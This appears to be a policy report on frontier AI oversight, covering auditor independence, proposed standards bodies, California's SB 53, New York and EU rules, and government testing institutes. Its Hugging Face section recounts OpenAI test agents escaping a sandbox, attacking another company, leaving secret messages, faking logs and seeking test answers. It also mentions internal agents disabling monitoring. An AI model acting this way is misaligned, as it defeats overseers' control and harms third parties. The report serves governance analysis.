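Organisations that evaluate frontier AI are funded by philanthropy and payments from developers. An evaluator that refuses developers' money is still not fully independent, because it needs access to their models. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes one report can withhold its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may pressure evaluators to soften their conclusions.

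Developers also negotiate most evaluation contracts privately, which lets them shop around for the easiest terms. Standard contracts would make that harder. METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer.

Brundage and colleagues would add several rules from finance. An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, and auditors should keep audits separate from consulting. Lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. Barring all shareholders from the team would exclude many of the few people who understand the technology.

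Cooling-off periods raise the same difficulty. A long gap between working for a developer and auditing it would reduce the auditor's familiarity with the company, but might leave too few auditors. One compromise is to let a recent employee do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor from elsewhere. The lead could end up supervising in name only, so Brundage and colleagues suggest making the lead sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

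Limits on an auditor's revenue from a single client may be harder to copy from other fields, where they are often 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17 per cent of its income from each one, so it would need other clients or a higher limit.

A more radical remedy is to have someone other than the developer pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues list four possible sources of funding and think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention.

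| Who pays | Why it might help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers that cover developers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little reason to investigate harms their policies exclude |
| A fund that a regulator runs | The auditor no longer depends on the developer for its fee | Politicians could cut the fund or put pressure on the regulator |
| Business customers in high-stakes fields, such as hospitals | They want to know whether the product is safe | Each customer may wait for another to pay |
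| A levy on the whole industry | Even a small levy could pay for many more audits | Developers may control the body that spends the money |

There is little evidence on how well any of these would work, so Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one yet. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Changing who pays would achieve little if the developer still chose the auditor, because the auditor would know the developer could pick someone else next year.

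### A public inspector of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want an AI version of the PCAOB, an "auditor of auditors". It would be a private non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but government would have the final say over its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their credentials for serious failures.

The board could test an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. If the first auditor reported that the hospital's chatbot handled 998 of 1,000 emergencies correctly, and the second found that it handled only 950 correctly, the board would investigate whether the first had chosen easy questions or ignored some failures.

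Such a board could itself fall under the influence of the people it is supposed to check, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Brundage and colleagues would guard against capture by developers or audit firms by filling much of the board with people from outside both industries and funding it from several sources. They would also let several governments appoint and remove board members, to guard against capture by any one of them. Governments that see their AI companies as a strategic asset may refuse to share that power.

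The board would inspect auditors, not developers, so while audits are voluntary, a developer could avoid the whole system by not having one. Creating a board with real powers would probably require legislation, which takes time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reports on how many audits take place and how good they are.

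### An industry-funded standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an institution that would test models itself. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. FINRA is a private body funded by the industry, but it is overseen by a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

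The new body would get most of its money from AI companies, because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would also encourage outside auditors to help with assessments and design new tests.

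Hassabis included some protection against capture. The federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. The body would consult frontier developers about its first tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

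Other leaders disagreed about how much power to leave outside government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day.

The companies have since moved ahead without the federal oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

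*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body.

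Removing government from the design matters because FINRA depends on it. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires most of them to belong to it and a federal regulator can overrule it. Under the September plan, three developers would create the organisation that decides who is fit to audit them. The conflict of interest would then extend to certification, since an auditor that displeased them could lose its certificate as well as its client.

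Capture could also harm competitors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of a report by The Information, describes fears that the body could become a barrier to rivals, especially open-source developers. The founders do not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but could do so later if those developers' models reach a threshold that the body would set. Membership rules are undecided, so a developer might have to meet standards that its rivals wrote.

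The industry route has advantages. The companies understand the technology, can pay for the testing and don't have to wait for Congress. A common standard for auditors would also make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Developers must also have a duty to fix what the testers find, which a body without enforcement powers could not impose.

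The timing is awkward as well, because the accord's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors may pass before the new body has certified anyone.

### Licensed verification organisations

Independent verification organisations would be private bodies that compete to check developers, with a licence from government. Several versions of the idea exist. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out one in seven parts:

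1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private verifiers. They must have technical and legal expertise and be independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose to seek certification. The verifier publishes safety and security standards, and audits the developer once a year to confirm that it meets them.
3. A certified developer receives protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
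4. The commission periodically audits each verifier and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. The protection does not apply if the developer behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
6. A verifier can withdraw the protection from a developer that fails to meet its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent verifier, such as one that ignores a developer's violations.

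Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to write thousands of convincing messages and empties the recipients' bank accounts. The victims could sue the criminal, if found. To sue the developer over its weak safeguards, they would have to show something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness.

The protection covers tort claims, which are lawsuits for wrongful injury or loss, but leaves consumer-protection and civil-rights laws in force. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people. The protection as Ball describes it also should not block a claim by a patient who received dangerous advice while using the hospital's chatbot normally, because the patient would not have misused it.

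Ball defends the shield by comparing AI with older technologies. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity supplier to pay for crimes its customers commit with electricity. Ball argues that AI will have so many uses that making developers pay for every misuse would be like making them pay for the harms of civilisation. Ball also argues that lawsuits would target the richest company involved rather than the most blameworthy, and that juries without expertise would set the first safety standards.

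The comparison with a phone company has limits. Ball acknowledges that governments regulate many of these older industries heavily. A developer can also train its model to refuse to write a fraudulent message, while a phone company carries calls without judging their contents. The shield would remove one financial incentive to improve such refusals, so the verifier's standards would have to replace that incentive.

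Ball suggests a milder version that would fully protect developers only against smaller claims, for example those below $500 million in property damage. For larger claims, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer could have no protection at all. Victims of a disaster would then have a better chance of compensation, but developers would have less reason to join.

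### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Competition among verifiers is meant to keep costs down and encourage better ways of checking. But a developer that can choose its verifier may choose the most lenient one, and strict verifiers would then lose business. Enron had the same problem, but the reward here is larger because the verifier would be selling protection from lawsuits as well as a good report.

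Ball's proposal makes leniency risky for developers. If two developers use the same lax verifier and one causes major harm, the commission can revoke the verifier's licence. Both developers then lose their protection, including the one that did nothing wrong. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with a reputation for being lax.

This would probably deter a developer from picking a notoriously bad verifier. It would work less well if a verifier's standards slipped gradually, because the developer would benefit from an easy audit immediately but be penalised only if the commission noticed. The penalty is also so severe that the commission might hesitate to use it. If one verifier had certified half of the frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once. Accounting has had a similar problem since Andersen's collapse reduced the number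 of dominant firms from five to four, which made it harder to accept losing another. If the commission could also fine a verifier, or suspend it from taking new clients, it would have penalties it could use more often.

Ball proposes separate rules to keep verifiers independent. Staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, and people who had recently worked for a frontier developer could not sit on a verifier's board. The law could also cap the proportion of staff with industry experience. To limit political interference, the commission would judge applicants only on technical ability and have no broad power to write its own rules.

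### The dispute over who is independent

In 2026, METR investigated after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics then singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

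Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials argued that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, so overlapping careers are hard to avoid.

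Curi reports no evidence that the marriage affected the investigation. Christiano did not yet hold the board seat, so it could have influenced METR only if METR's staff knew that the appointment was likely. But outsiders cannot check what people expected at the time. Nobody would need to argue about motives if a rule required investigators to disclose their close relatives' roles and barred those relatives from joining the developer's board for a fixed period after the investigation.

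The two complaints also imply opposite biases. Friendship with a developer might make an evaluator too lenient, while a strong belief that AI is dangerous might make one too harsh. Share sales and cooling-off periods can reduce financial and personal ties, but they don't change beliefs. A better safeguard would be to publish the methods and have a second team with different views repeat the work.

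Replacing the present evaluators would create other conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, but it also depends on clients for its income. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. They would have the expertise and a reason to look hard for faults, but they would also gain from delaying a rival and seeing its technology.

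The new standards body could face the same dispute. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers include Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. If Barnes became an adviser while METR sought certification as an auditor, she would need to stay out of the decision on METR.

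## What do disclosure laws require, and are they enforced?

Companies can stop following the White House accord whenever they choose. A legislature can make such promises binding without writing its own safety standard, by requiring each developer to publish a safety framework and making it illegal to violate that framework. For example, if a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the state can fine the developer for skipping the test.

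California was the first US state to pass a disclosure law for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Apart from protecting whistleblowers, it mainly requires developers to publish information, make reports and tell the truth.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. A hospital that puts someone else's model on its website has no duties under the Act.

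| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | No later than release |
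| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warn a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |
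| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones this extends to statements about following their frameworks | At all times |

The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. But a description can be thin, and a developer could cover outside assessors by writing only that it brings them in "when appropriate". According to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

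Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
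- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to produce that behaviour

If the hospital's chatbot told a patient with chest pain to wait three weeks and the patient died, the developer would probably not have to report it. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm.

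Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the section on penalties applies only to large developers, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major launch. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might have more influence, especially if the company sells to hospitals or banks.

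The company can also change the framework, which weakens its duty to follow it. Suppose a developer promises to have outsiders test each model and then finds that they can't finish before a launch on 10 June. It could drop the promise on 1 June, release the model on time, and publish the new framework with its reasons by 1 July. The release would not break the framework then in force. The report accompanying the model would still have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so an attentive reader could notice the change.

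Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The office must publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027, so until then outsiders have no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

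### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same plan as SB 53, with three main differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation but $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

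Illinois has also enacted a law focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Three large states now have such laws, which gives developers some reason to write one framework that satisfies all three.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, a little over six months after the law took effect. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models got out.

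About 700 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Both figures come from a later legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test OpenAI had set them. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or product availability.

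Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face published an account on 16 July, and OpenAI published its own on 21 July. The delay matters because an incident-reporting law depends on developers noticing what their models do.

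Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Why California received no mandatory report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The agents had injured nobody and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident did not fit any of the first three kinds of critical safety incident.

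Whether the incident counts as deception of the developer is harder to decide. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deception that the developer designed the evaluation to elicit. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published an investigation of the incident. They found that agents had left one another secret messages and had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports.

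Faking a log looks like an attempt to deceive whoever monitors it, so California could argue that OpenAI should have reported the incident if the state could also show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that agents trying to cheat on a test are a long way from causing 50 deaths. The Act does not specify how to measure the increase in risk, and no court has interpreted that requirement. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still considered it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had to be reported, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

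OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but not a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without reaching anyone else's computers, even though such a case might be the earliest warning of a larger problem.

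A bill Bauer-Kahan introduced in December 2026 would lower the catastrophic threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, let a state agency shut down models in an emergency, and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The disclosure requirement matters most for cases like Hugging Face, because even a threshold of one injury would not cover an attack that hurt nobody.

If developers had to report every small failure, the office receiving the reports might get thousands a week and miss the important one. Models misbehave constantly in testing, which is partly meant to expose such failures. A workable rule might require developers to report promptly whenever a model reaches systems it had no permission to use, and to submit a quarterly count of lesser failures. The state would then learn about an escape before it had to assess the damage.

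### California's lawsuit

Because SB 53 did not mandate a report, public authorities had to ask for information. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). At the federal level, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers.

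Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation it controls on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The case relies on two areas of California law that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing put the public and critical infrastructure at risk.

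The complaint makes four main allegations:

- **Recklessness.** OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.
- **Deception.** OpenAI assured the public that it had strong safeguards while it disregarded its own policies.
- **Incomplete disclosure.** OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.
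- **Obstruction.** OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

On obstruction, the complaint alleges that the subpoena produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The attorney general also pointed to OpenAI's admission in October that it had found agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

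OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. It said it had notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

A court has yet to rule on these allegations. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 may partly reflect how OpenAI counted, since losing control of an agent for a few seconds inside a closed system is less serious than attacking another company. But the attorney general learned the higher figure only by investigating, which suggests voluntary disclosure left out a great deal.

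OpenAI's point about other companies could also work against it. If the whole industry knew that models tried to escape from tests, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape.

The independent report also does not settle what OpenAI knew beforehand. The company had noticed irregular activity in May, but it limited METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the failures. They could therefore describe the agents' actions in much more detail than the managers' response.

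The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled. The other remedies would probably matter more. Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it improperly obtained, and surrender any profits from the conduct.

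An advantage of using general law is that the attorney general does not have to prove that an incident threatened 50 lives. But a judge must then decide, case by case and after the event, how carefully a company should test an experimental model. SB 53 was meant to let officials see dangers earlier.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers to obtain information. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training material, and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do. A firm adapting a model for the hospital's chatbot would therefore be legally entitled to information that an American firm might have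 to negotiate for. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

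A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They also send the office a report on each new model with systemic risk, covering its dangers and the measures against them. They must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

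The code sets a different deadline for each type of serious incident. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A single death can therefore trigger the duty to report. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could also count as a cybersecurity breach, although a developer might argue that the duty doesn't cover an experimental model it has not yet put on the market.

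Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses the code must still follow the law and find another way to show that it complies.

The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, that would be up to $1.5 billion.

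| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

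Companies with models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but the proposal would not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. By early December it had held that power for only four months, which is little time to investigate a frontier developer, hear its defence and impose a fine. In the year before August, the AI Office had offered to help signatories that were not yet following the whole code, and not to treat them as having broken their commitments. The Act gives Europe much better tools than California has, but Europe does not yet have a record that shows how firmly officials will use them.

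### Principles and rules in law

Lawmakers also have to decide how specific a duty should be. A legal principle might require developers to keep the risk of their models helping with biological weapons acceptably low. A rule might require two outside teams to test each model for that danger and send their results to a regulator 30 days before release. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) compares the two approaches.

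A rule is easier to follow and enforce than a principle because anyone can count the teams and the days. But the required test may be out of date within a year, and a company can pass it while ignoring a danger its drafters never considered. A principle covers new dangers as they appear, but developers may not know in advance what they have to do, and regulators need enough expertise to challenge a bad interpretation.

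Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles and adding more rules as people learn which safety practices work. They argue that the risks are changing quickly and are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve them. Their recommendation depends on regulators closely overseeing how developers apply the principles, and on governments urgently building up the expertise needed for that oversight.

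Unlike a company's published ethics principles, a legal principle gives someone outside the company the authority to decide that the company's interpretation is wrong.

SB 53 fits neither approach well. It has precise rules about paperwork, such as the 15-day deadline, but no general duty to keep catastrophic risks low. A large developer must follow its framework, but the Act does not require the framework to be good. The EU comes closer to what Schuett and colleagues propose, because it imposes a broad duty to reduce systemic risks, adds detail through a code, and lets the AI Office question what a developer has done.

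### Should disclosure come first?

*Regulating the Frontier* argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the results, and public bodies verify what they say.

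Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee and one of the report's writers, now works for Anthropic, and Ball, who served on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves are a reason to examine how much verification the report would require of companies, though they do not make its argument wrong.

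Starting with disclosure makes the most sense where nobody knows what a good rule would be. A legislature that fixed a list of mandatory tests in 2023, for example, would probably have said little about AI agents breaking out of a test environment. Disclosure can also support stricter laws later. If ten developers describe the same precaution in their frameworks and one omits it, lawmakers have a reason to ask why, and some evidence that the precaution is practical.

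The Hugging Face incident exposed the weakness in this plan. SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence about dangerous behaviour. But in this case, the most important of the law's first year, the public learned what had happened from the victim, the developer's voluntary disclosures, and outside investigators whom the developer had let in on its own terms. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen independent evaluation. Their argument therefore supports amending the law as much as keeping it.

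SB 53 is particularly weak on verification. Officials can read what a developer publishes or sends them, but the Act gives them no power to enter the company and test its models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

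Even a well-informed official may struggle to prove that a company broke a standard it wrote for itself. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a new coding model without following its own framework. The group argued that a model so capable at hacking needed extra safeguards against acting outside human control. OpenAI denied the violation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do.

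The dispute shows why it is hard to enforce a standard that a company wrote for itself. If the wording allowed both readings, OpenAI would benefit from ambiguity in its own text. Companies already had reasons to avoid precise promises, and SB 53 adds another, the risk of a fine.

Legislators could reduce that incentive without writing technical standards themselves. A law could require every company to specify in its framework details such as which test result would stop a release and who could overrule that decision. It could also make changes to a framework take effect only after the company had published them, so that a company could not loosen a promise a week before breaking it. A regulator could reject frameworks that were too vague to check.

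California has considered stronger measures before. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the OpenAI incident, though nobody can test that now. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of Wiener's SB 53 also included annual audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

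Restoring the audits would still leave each company writing its own standard. But an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have compared the framework with what staff did before the coding model's release, and asked them what they knew in May about agents escaping from tests.

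## What does government testing before release achieve?

Government testing before release can reveal a model's dangerous abilities to officials and give the developer time to fix faults. The American and British governments each have an institute that tests frontier models, often before release. But both institutes depend on the developer's consent, and neither can order a company to delay a release. SB 53 gives California's officials no power to test a developer's models.

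### The American and British institutes

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it has done most of its work as CAISI.

CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, which continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines how the tests work:

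1. The developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, frequently in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed.
2. CAISI's staff test it, sometimes with experts from other agencies and in classified facilities.
3. The experts give feedback, and CAISI shares information with the developer, which may then improve the model voluntarily.
4. CAISI can assess the model again after release.

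By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

The tests focus on national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main subjects. A model could pass all of these tests and still give dangerous medical advice, such as telling a hospital patient with chest pain to wait three weeks. But government testers can examine some dangers that private testers can't. In Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gives the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

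NIST also expects CAISI to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This role could make CAISI reluctant to publish a finding that a foreign regulator might use against an American company.

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI has about $15 million this year and roughly 30 people. Like CAISI, the British institute has no regulatory powers, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

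The best public evidence that the tests achieve something comes from the developers' system cards. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. The difference may be due to money and staff, but CAISI may also have reported faults privately. The comparison doesn't show how thoroughly the companies fixed what the British testers found.

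### Political control of CAISI

The public has learned less about CAISI's work since the spring of 2026. A few days after CAISI announced its new agreements in May, it deleted the announcement at the White House's request. Gold's sources said the White House thought the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put that order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

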